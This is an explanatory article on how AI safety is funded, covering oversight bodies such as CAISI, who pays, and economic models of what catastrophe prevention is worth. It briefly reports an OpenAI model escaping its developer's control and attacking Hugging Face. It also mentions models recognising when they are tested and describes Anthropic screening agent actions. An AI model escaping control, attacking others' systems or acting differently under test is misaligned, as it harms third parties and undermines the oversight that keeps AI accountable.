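# Paying for AI Safety: Engineering Safeguards, Standing Oversight Bodies and Why Funding for Them Varies

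## What is being paid for, and who can pay

Spending on AI safety is money that companies, governments and donors use to prevent accidents with artificial intelligence and deliberate misuse of it. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. Some accidents have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its models had escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI tool company, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

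Protection against such events comes in two forms. An engineering safeguard is a technical measure that makes a system less likely to cause harm, or that limits the harm. Examples include levees, automatic train brakes, and the research, monitoring and security work that makes an AI model safer. A standing oversight body is a permanent organisation, with staff and a recurring budget, that tests, inspects, investigates or regulates. Some can compel firms to act, while others can only advise. Societies have been buying both kinds of protection against floods, train crashes and reactor accidents for much longer than against AI, and they have readily paid for some protections and refused to fund others.

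### A levee and the board that inspects it

A levee is a bank, nearly always of earth, that keeps a river off the land behind it. About 23 million Americans live or work behind one, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Levees* (2025). A levee needs no inspector on the day of a flood, but someone has to inspect it beforehand, because water seeps through and underneath levees in ways that are hard to detect and the average American levee is 61 years old. A Louisiana statute, *§330.2. Board of commissioners; powers and duties*, makes commissioners responsible for the care and inspection of levees and lets them enter private land to do it. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Why Inspection?*, federal engineers typically make a visual check of the levees in their own programme every year, and a team from several disciplines carries out a fuller periodic inspection.

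Inspection does little good without money for repairs. Local officials in Pajaro, California, had warned for years that their 1949 levee was dangerous, but home and business values were too low to justify repair under the federal government's cost-benefit formula, which weighs the money value of a project's expected benefits against its costs. The levee breached in 2023. The flood displaced thousands of people, and the surrounding county lost more than $450 million in agriculture. It is more common for a levee's condition not to be known at all. Only about 31% of the country's levee systems have had a risk assessment, and more than a third have no identified owner.

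AI has the same pairing, but a couple of its institutions are harder to place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. Its staff do engineering work, but it is a standing oversight body because its funding pays for a permanent capacity to examine other people's systems, and any weakness its testers find remains until the developer repairs it. CAISI cannot require the repair. As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Its British counterpart also lacks direct regulatory powers.

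Private auditors are the other awkward case, because they provide oversight without a public board. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed type of licensed, expert body that would check whether an AI system meets set criteria. At present developers usually choose and pay their own evaluators. The paper compares this to credit rating before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. It proposes that a public or non-profit body decide who qualifies as an auditor and review the auditors' work. Hiring private auditors would therefore leave the standing body with a smaller role, one level up, but probably wouldn't remove the need for one.

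### Three sums that debates run together

People who argue over "the cost of AI safety" can mean any of three things. One is the price of a technical safeguard, which is what it costs to build and run. Another is the budget of an oversight body, which covers its staff, offices and equipment. The third is compliance costs, which are what firms spend or forgo to obey a rule, including paperwork, delayed sales and any safeguards they would not otherwise have bought.

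An invented example shows how much these costs can differ. Suppose a government sets up an AI inspectorate with $10 million a year and the power to order safeguards. It orders ten developers to install $100 million of security and monitoring each, or $1 billion in all. The developers had already planned to spend $200 million of this, so the order adds $800 million to their spending. They also pay $50 million for lawyers and reports, and lose $250 million in profit because their products come out later.

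| Sum | Amount in the example |
|---|---|
| Budget of the inspectorate | $10 million |
| Price of the safeguards | $1,000 million |
| Compliance costs ($800m + $50m + $250m) | $1,100 million |

The column can't simply be added up, because $800 million appears in it twice. The politics depend on how the sums look to a developer. If taxpayers fund the inspectorate, developers save nothing directly when its budget line is abolished, but they save $1.1 billion when its powers are. If the developers fund it through fees, each pays $1 million, less than 1% of the $110 million that the order costs it. A company could therefore fight the inspectorate hard without caring about its budget. It might attack the budget anyway, because an inspectorate with no staff can't issue orders.

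Supporters of the inspectorate can make a mistake here too. If they defend it because it costs only $10 million, they leave out about 99% of the total cost. Whether that total is worth paying depends on the harm that the safeguards prevent, which neither side has mentioned.

Some evidence suggests that the third sum drives resistance in practice. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends encouraging safety through tax credits and government purchasing, arguing that these impose no compliance costs and so avoid the opposition that mandates meet. That is an advocate's prediction, and a tax credit shifts the cost to taxpayers. Nobody knows compliance costs well. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S* asked three chatbots to play compliance officers at firms under new rules, and got estimates much higher than the official ones. Chatbot guesses are weak evidence that the official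 figures are wrong, but the exercise suggests how little hard data there is.

### Four payers

Developers can pay for protection out of their own revenue or their investors' capital, and they may recover part of the cost from customers through higher prices. Taxpayers pay through the government budget. FedScoop reported that CAISI, for instance, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years.

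Regulated firms can also pay through fees required by law. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials, one of several precedents that Kalkar and colleagues collect. A firm can't skip such a fee, as it could its own safety spending, and the money goes to the overseer instead of the general treasury, where a tax would go. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes something in between, a tax on the AI sector to provide steady revenue for monitoring and enforcement. How steady that revenue would be depends on whether the legislature reserved it for that use.

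Donors are the fourth group, and they matter more in AI than in most industries. Organisations that assess AI systems generally get their funding from a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

These labels describe who makes the payment, but they don't settle who ultimately bears the cost or who is in charge. A fee can be passed on to customers through higher prices, just as a developer's own costs can. In Britain, the financial regulator can require a firm to undergo an outside review and can appoint the reviewer itself, but the firm pays either way. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses an irrevocable trust to fund the board that hears appeals against its content decisions. The trust began with $130 million over six years, which Meta can't take back, but the board still depends on Meta for later top-ups. Kalkar and colleagues want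 AI developers to pay into a compulsory pool whose administrator would pick the auditor, so that paying would give developers no say over the result.

### Why those who could pay often don't

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut out the people who didn't pay. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are standard examples. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI, drawing on work by Paul Samuelson in 1954 and Mancur Olson in 1965. The idea fits only partly. Knowledge of how to make models safe spreads and doesn't wear out, but the researchers and computing capacity that produce it are scarce, and the organizations that have them can keep them to themselves.

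Two separate problems follow, which another invented example illustrates. Suppose a certain safety technique would save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses and save people outside the industry $200 million, for a total benefit of $300 million. If the technique costs $60 million, no developer gains by paying for it alone. All five would gain by splitting the bill at $12 million each, but each would gain more if the other four paid, so each waits, which is called free riding. If the technique costs $150 million, even a perfectly cooperative industry would refuse to pay, because it would get back only $100 million, although the total benefit is twice the cost. This second problem arises from harm to third parties, which economists call an externality.

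A joint venture can stop free riding among the developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that the law could bring one about by making developers insure themselves through a company they owned together, which would in effect push them into shared safety research. Getting the industry to count the other $200 million takes public money, a rule, or legal liability for the damage. But liability has a limit, because a firm can't pay more in damages than it has. An essay in Lawfare calls this the judgment-proof problem.

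Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a version of this in a supply chain where one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may spend too little on safety because its customers don't pay it for all the value that a safer model creates. The competing product firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. So competition can raise safety spending in one part of a market even when the provider underspends. The analysis is mathematical and uses no spending data.

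Developers also have their own reasons to pay for safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that a developer can lose its users' trust after a dangerous release, and Blomquist and colleagues observe that some safety work also makes models more capable and so easier to sell. The same 2025 report said that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and it argued from economic theory and evidence from other industries. The theory gives good grounds to expect a shortfall but can't be used to estimate its size.

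Governments also face the free-rider problem with one another, since a safer model built in one country protects people in others. Olson allowed that an actor with a large enough stake will pay for a public good whatever the others do, and this exception may matter here.

### Permission to spend and money to spend

Building a levee is a one-time cost, but mowing, patching and inspecting it cost money every year. An oversight body's costs are almost all recurring, because they are mostly salaries. AI safeguards involve both kinds of cost. Research takes a large sum at the start, and anyone can then reuse the result, but monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use, and a new version of the model can make an old test result worthless.

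Legislatures often provide one-off funding quickly. The US Congress typically passes supplemental appropriations for urgent and unforeseen needs such as natural disasters, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* explains. Such funding can rebuild a levee, but it is a poor way to employ an inspector for thirty years. The National Committee on Levee Safety, which Congress directed to plan a national programme, is dormant in 2026, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Levee Safety*.

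In the United States, Congress can authorise a sum for some purpose without providing it, because the money comes from a separate law called an appropriation. *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2012) describes these as sequential steps set by House and Senate rules, not by the Constitution. Congress has authorised $54 million a year for the National Levee Safety Program. The American Society of Civil Engineers found that Congress appropriated a total of $29.5 million from fiscal 2021 to early 2025, all of it for the programme's database. That total is a little over half of one year's authorised sum.

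Congress can also fund programmes it has not authorised. The Senate Appropriations Committee's page *Budget Process* notes that some Treasury programmes receive funds despite never having had an explicit authorisation of appropriations. CAISI, too, was receiving $10 million a year before Congress had written it into law. A bill to do that, which the House science committee advanced in June 2026, would authorise $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Even if the bill passes, appropriators could keep providing $10 million, or provide nothing. Authorisation would, however, give CAISI some permanence. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that Obernolte told a hearing it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency.

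### Reasons offered for paying or refusing

Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Governments value small reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million in the United States. Willingness to pay can differ from what anyone spends and from what people tell pollsters. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86% of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed down. As they report it, respondents weighed safety against speed, and no sum of money was mentioned.

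Seven explanations for why willingness varies come up repeatedly. They are hypotheses, and several could be true at once.

- People pay after a recent disaster and lose interest as the memory fades. Obernolte cited the attack on Hugging Face when he argued for a larger CAISI.
- They pay for results they can see. A prevented accident leaves nothing to look at, and a testing body that keeps its findings private has even less to show; CAISI has stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November.
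- Concentrated costs produce organised opponents. A few firms that each stand to lose a great deal will lobby harder than millions of people who each stand to gain a little.
- Payers doubt that the measure works. Several leading developers have adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on how effective these are in the long run.
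- Some people want the protection and distrust the payee, whether that is an agency, a developer or an auditor on the developer's payroll.
- Competition makes safety look expensive to any firm or country that expects its rivals to skip it.
- Protection lasts where it has its own source of money, such as a fee or a reserved tax, and doesn't have to win a new vote every year.

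## What protection from an AI catastrophe is worth on paper

Economists have estimated what a country should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, using the same method that governments use for road safety and air pollution. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to slightly lower their risk of death, not on what they would accept to die. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

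Governments put a monetary value on preventing one death, called the value of a statistical life. They estimate it by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

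### From a 1% risk to 5% of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to existential risk, here the chance that AI causes human extinction. He multiplied a 1% risk of death by $10 million and got $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). But the money would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and a country could pay it over two decades at $5,000 per person a year, or roughly 5% of GDP.

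Jones took the idea from Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. He concedes that 4% was not necessarily the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues used an early mortality estimate of 0.44% and found that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

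The $100,000 is the most an average person would pay to remove the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth a tenth as much. Jones built a model to account for this.

### How the model works

One representative person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x, for a period of about ten years. At the end of the period humanity either dies out or carries on. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

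u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, δ(x) is the probability of extinction given spending x, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts the future by about 1% a year. The utility function is u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ). Jones sets θ, which measures risk aversion, at 2, so a person who consumes twice as much gets a quarter as much satisfaction from an extra dollar. Being dead has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more than that.

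The risk falls with spending like this:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The starting risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The rate α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises, with each extra dollar removing less risk than the one before. Jones chooses α by assuming, in his baseline, that a country spending an entire year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of the removable risk.

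The person should keep spending until one more dollar of safety adds only as much expected satisfaction as one more dollar of consumption. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. Jones rearranges this condition into a simpler one:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the effectiveness of that spending, measured as the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, is v. It is about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With an η of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

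Jones then solved the full model numerically. If half of a 1% risk is removable, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the right parameters, he also ran 10 million simulations. These varied the starting risk from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, the length of the period from 5 to 20 years, and how effectively spending reduces the risk. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

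None of those runs gives any weight to future generations. When Jones added one future generation the size of the present population, the average rose to 18.4%.

The 65.1% depends on the ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the chance that such spending is right. Only one run in twenty starts from a risk below 0.1%, so few of the simulations reflect the views of people who think the risk is that low.

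### A smaller risk, or weaker safeguards

Readers who doubt the baseline can redo the calculation. The ceiling in the table below is the value of eliminating all the removable risk at $10 million per life, spread over ten years and expressed as a share of GDP. The last column gives the optimum in Jones's model.

| Starting risk and removable share | Ceiling per person | Ceiling, % of GDP a year | Jones's optimum, % of GDP a year |
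|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, half removable | $50,000 | 5.9 | 15.8 |
| 0.5%, half removable | $25,000 | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| 0.1%, half removable | $5,000 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1%, one-fifth removable | $20,000 | 2.4 | 5.9 |

If the risk is a tenth of the baseline, optimal spending is zero. Eliminating the removable part of the risk would still be worth $5,000 a person, but even the first dollar spent buys less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction. If spending can remove only a fifth of a 1% risk, optimal spending is still 5.9%, but it falls to zero if only a tenth of the risk can be removed.

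But the table also shows a problem with the model. Nobody should pay more to remove part of a risk than removing all of it is worth, yet the optimum exceeds the ceiling in three of the four rows. Jones's own figures have the same problem. He values removing all the removable risk in his baseline at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

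The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over a ten-year period. If both use ten-year periods, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption instead of 180. The first dollar of safety spending in the baseline then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the optimal spending is zero.

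So the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios can't be taken at face value. The $100,000 ceiling still holds, because it doesn't depend on the model. But the case for 1% requires safety spending to work much better than Jones assumed. In his baseline, spending an entire year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, lowers the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. That may well be too pessimistic about the first few billion dollars, which would pay for the most promising work.

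### A planner who would give up almost everything

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of all humanity, in a world where AI has taken over the most important decisions and the economy can grow by 30% a year. This planner would give up 87.5% of total consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

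Several assumptions push the figure up. The risk is ten times Jones's baseline. Survivors enjoy explosive growth, so people would lose much more to extinction than an ordinary lifetime. The planner also counts the whole future of humanity, discounted at 3% a year, while Jones's baseline counts one person's remaining years. Finally, the calculation has no equivalent of Jones's α and assumes that the payment always works, so 87.5% is what the planner would pay for guaranteed protection, which nobody can provide.

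Growiec and Prettner also claim that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even on the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. This claim doesn't hold up, because the scenario they price begins after AI has already taken over. It has a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, such a takeover has a probability of only 1 in 200, so the risk they price is about 200 times his estimate.

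### Testing the premises

Jones's 1% is low by the standards of AI researchers. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list other estimates as far apart as 0.38%, from "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), and above 95%, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. There is no record of past extinctions to check these estimates against. Shulman and Thornley, who themselves take the risk seriously, note that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the question changed slightly.

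This uncertainty makes it impossible to name a correct budget, but even the low estimates of the risk could justify a lot of spending. At LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, the ceiling on spending is $1,000 a person. Spread over two decades, that is $50 a person each year, or $17 billion a year for the United States. CAISI's annual budget is 1,700 times smaller.

The value of a statistical life may also be the wrong figure to use for extinction. It is based on risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. People can't keep paying in proportion as a risk grows, because someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death usually doesn't have $10 million to avoid certain death. This suggests that simply multiplying the value of a statistical life by the larger risk gives too high a number.

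The other difficulty is that extinction also prevents every later generation from existing, which many people would consider a loss beyond the deaths themselves. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary argument that natural selection should favour more caution about shared risks, because a population can replace members who die one at a time but can't recover if everyone dies at once. Both points suggest a higher price, but it is hard to say whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

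The estimates also assume that spending more makes AI safer. Engineers can estimate how much protection an extra metre of levee provides, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present his paper, doubts that money is what matters. In *i think we will be ok*, he writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, safety mainly requires society to give up growth, and funding research does little to reduce the risk. His point applies less well to misuse by people, which he expects to become a danger sooner. Developers can already pay to guard a model against theft and to monitor how customers use it.

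Even effective research can use only so much money at once. One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide were working in 2022 on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The field has grown since, but $290 billion would have given each of them more than $700 million a year. Some of the money could go to computer chips and secure data centres, which a government can buy faster than it can train researchers. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a whole decade, about 1/290 of what 1% of GDP would provide over the same period.

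### What the United States pays to stop asteroids

Calculations like Jones's show what people ought to pay if the assumptions are right. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares these calculations with what a government actually spends on asteroid defence. An asteroid, like an AI disaster, could destroy a city or kill everyone, and a country that prevents either one also protects people in countries that paid nothing.

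In 2005 Congress required NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first provided hardly any money for the search. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA received funding for a spacecraft to deliberately hit an asteroid. In 2022 the spacecraft hit one that posed no danger and changed its path. By Chevalier's rough count, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, and about $300 million in 2025.

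She then worked out what value of life would justify this spending. She puts the chance of an asteroid disaster that devastates the United States at 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which in a population of 340 million saves about 4,100 lives on average. If the total cost was $3 billion, which she considers a generous estimate, the government paid about $0.75 million for each life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

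Paying a low price for something doesn't by itself show that the buyer places a low value on it, since it may have been a bargain. Chevalier's inference depends on assuming that another $3 billion would have bought just as much protection again. In that case, a government that valued a life at $7.5 million should have kept spending. She accepts that further protection may cost more, which would make her figure too low, but she still thinks spending falls short of the official benchmark.

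Voters don't seem to be the obstacle. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority among NASA's tasks and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. But calling something a priority is easier than accepting a tax to pay for it.

Chevalier suggests several reasons for the gap. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may want protection but be unable to judge whether the government is buying enough of it. This is even harder to judge for AI, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Countries may also be relying on one another to pay. By her estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, which is in line with its lower income, and other countries spend almost nothing.

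Free riding could be worse with AI because developing it is profitable. If the United States restrained its developers, other countries might speed up, which would undo some of the reduction in risk. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but her evidence gives reason to doubt that governments will invest as much as he suggests.

### The growth that caution gives up

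Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. His example has AI raising living standards by 10% a year, while each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending the world. Society should continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and Jones takes yearly consumption to be about $40,000. Multiplying 1% by 6 gives 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so the society should go ahead. As people get richer their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

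How long they should go on depends on how much people enjoy additional wealth. With logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should go on for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, as in the 2025 paper, extra wealth soon adds little satisfaction, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all under either assumption.

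Growiec and Prettner found the same sensitivity to risk aversion. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility, but no more than about 0.28% when risk aversion rises to 1.5, which they regard as more realistic. When a modest change in one parameter changes the answer this much, people can't use the model to settle whether to build a technology, but they can use it to understand why they disagree.

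The calculation changes if AI cures diseases and lengthens lives, because survival, unlike extra consumption, doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Jones found that falling death rates could justify taking large risks of extinction, even for a society that cares a great deal about the future. This is the best economic argument against a long pause, but it is weaker against paying for safeguards while development continues, which is the case the 2025 paper considers.

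### Precaution with dangers of its own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a broader objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under some versions of the precautionary principle, governments should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. Sunstein pointed out that the action may cause harm too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market to avoid side effects may leave patients to die of the disease. Here the principle forbids both approving the drug and withholding it, so it gives no guidance.

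Efforts to make AI safer can do harm. A pause could delay new medicines or let a less careful country take the lead. Research that makes models safer can also make them more capable. A test that misses a danger could leave people overconfident.

The usual reply is to estimate and compare the risks on both sides, as cost-benefit analysis tries to do. Sunstein generally favoured that approach, and also accepted a narrower principle of special precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His objection is much stronger against banning or halting AI than against hiring more testers. Hiring testers may waste money, but it delays a cure only if a release has to wait for their work.

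### When the expected loss is infinite

Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, argued that cost-benefit analysis can fail completely for extreme events. People have too little experience of such events to rule them out, so the estimated probability of worse and worse disasters may fall only slowly, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a disaster's severity only halves its probability. Each increase then adds five times as much expected loss as the one before, and the total has no limit. By that reasoning, a society should pay almost anything for a small reduction in the risk.

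William Nordhaus, another climate economist, answered that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People cross roads, so they don't behave as if a tiny chance of ruin were infinitely bad. If the worst possible loss is finite, so is the expected loss, and the ordinary method works again. Weitzman recognised that limiting the loss would give a finite answer, but that answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit.

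The AI calculations follow Nordhaus in assigning death zero utility and life a finite price. But when Growiec and Prettner assume low risk aversion and fast growth, a successful AI future becomes infinitely valuable for many discount rates, so their planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Few people would follow that advice, which comes from the same kind of mathematics that leads Weitzman's society to spend almost everything on protection.

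### What the ordinary test already supports

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest case, arguing that the interests of living people are enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophe than they do now. Their argument does not rely on infinite values or appeal to distant generations. Some philosophers argue that governments should prevent extinction mainly because of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy built on this view, because it could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

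In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They use published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk from AI over the next century at 10%. They get about a 1% chance that an average American alive today will die in one of these catastrophes in the next decade. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and that they judge would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

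Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one would be at least five-ninths. The package therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs now and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans who are already alive.

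These are cautious choices, except for the 0.1 points. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by imagining a thousand versions of the world and asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, which explains their judgement but isn't evidence for it. The figure is also about twenty times higher than in Jones's baseline, where $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.005 points. The comparison is rough because their package also pays for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

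The package looks less impressive beside other ways of saving lives. American health analysts have often used a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. At that price, Shulman and Thornley's method puts the benefit at about $206 billion, or half the package's cost. They consider the limit outdated. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion, slightly more than the cost. One could fairly argue that cheaper ways to save lives should come first, at least if the package reduces risk by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would multiply the benefits by five.

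They also point out that some measures would be too expensive for one country but worthwhile for several. A $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would fail their test if the United States paid for all of it, but could pass if a group of countries shared the cost. To do that, they would have to overcome the free riding that Chevalier describes.

AI accounts for up to $10 billion of the package. On the cautious assumptions about the value of life and discounting, that money would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI over the decade is about 1%, as Ord's estimate roughly implies, the spending would have to reduce that risk by 1/650 of its size. If the risk is ten times lower, the spending would have to reduce it by 1/65. Nobody has measured whether safety work can achieve such reductions, but this standard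 is much easier to meet than the one for spending 1% of GDP every year.

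## What AI companies and donors spend on technical safeguards

Frontier developers fund several kinds of engineering safeguard besides alignment research. Monitoring checks what a model does once it is in use. Containment isolates a model from outside systems during testing, and information security protects it from theft. Testers also look for dangerous abilities before a release. These safeguards require staff, computing capacity and time, and only some of this can be identified in a company's accounts.

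### Staff, compute and delay

A single piece of alignment research can be very cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a 2026 project in which nine AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, worked on a safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the targeted performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. But the agents had a numerical score to improve, which many safety questions lack.

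Monitoring AI agents is an ongoing cost. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that in August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000.

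Testing mainly requires time. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A test that delays a release therefore reduces sales. Anthropic also warned that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which limits what testers can learn however long they take.

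### Safety in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic disclosed its finances in 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. Its operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

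The draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September gave no figure for safety research. Anthropic said that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

Anthropic has published one figure for safety's share of its compute. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, it reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic called this conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. The figure is the company's measurement of itself, and the economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that it rests on best-effort labels for a single week.

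News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni interpreted it as safety's share of the research that AI carried out by itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, which would mean it does not measure safety work.

The 6% can be turned into a rough sum of money. Gan reports from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users. Suppose that 73% was all research and that the July share held throughout. Safety compute then cost

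0.06 × 0.73 × $8.95 billion ≈ $390 million

for the half-year, or about 4% of the compute bill and a little over 2% of operating costs. Free users and internal work would bring the figure down, and the salaries of safety staff would raise it. At this rate one developer would spend almost $8 billion in a decade, not far short of the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allowed the US government for AI safety and governance.

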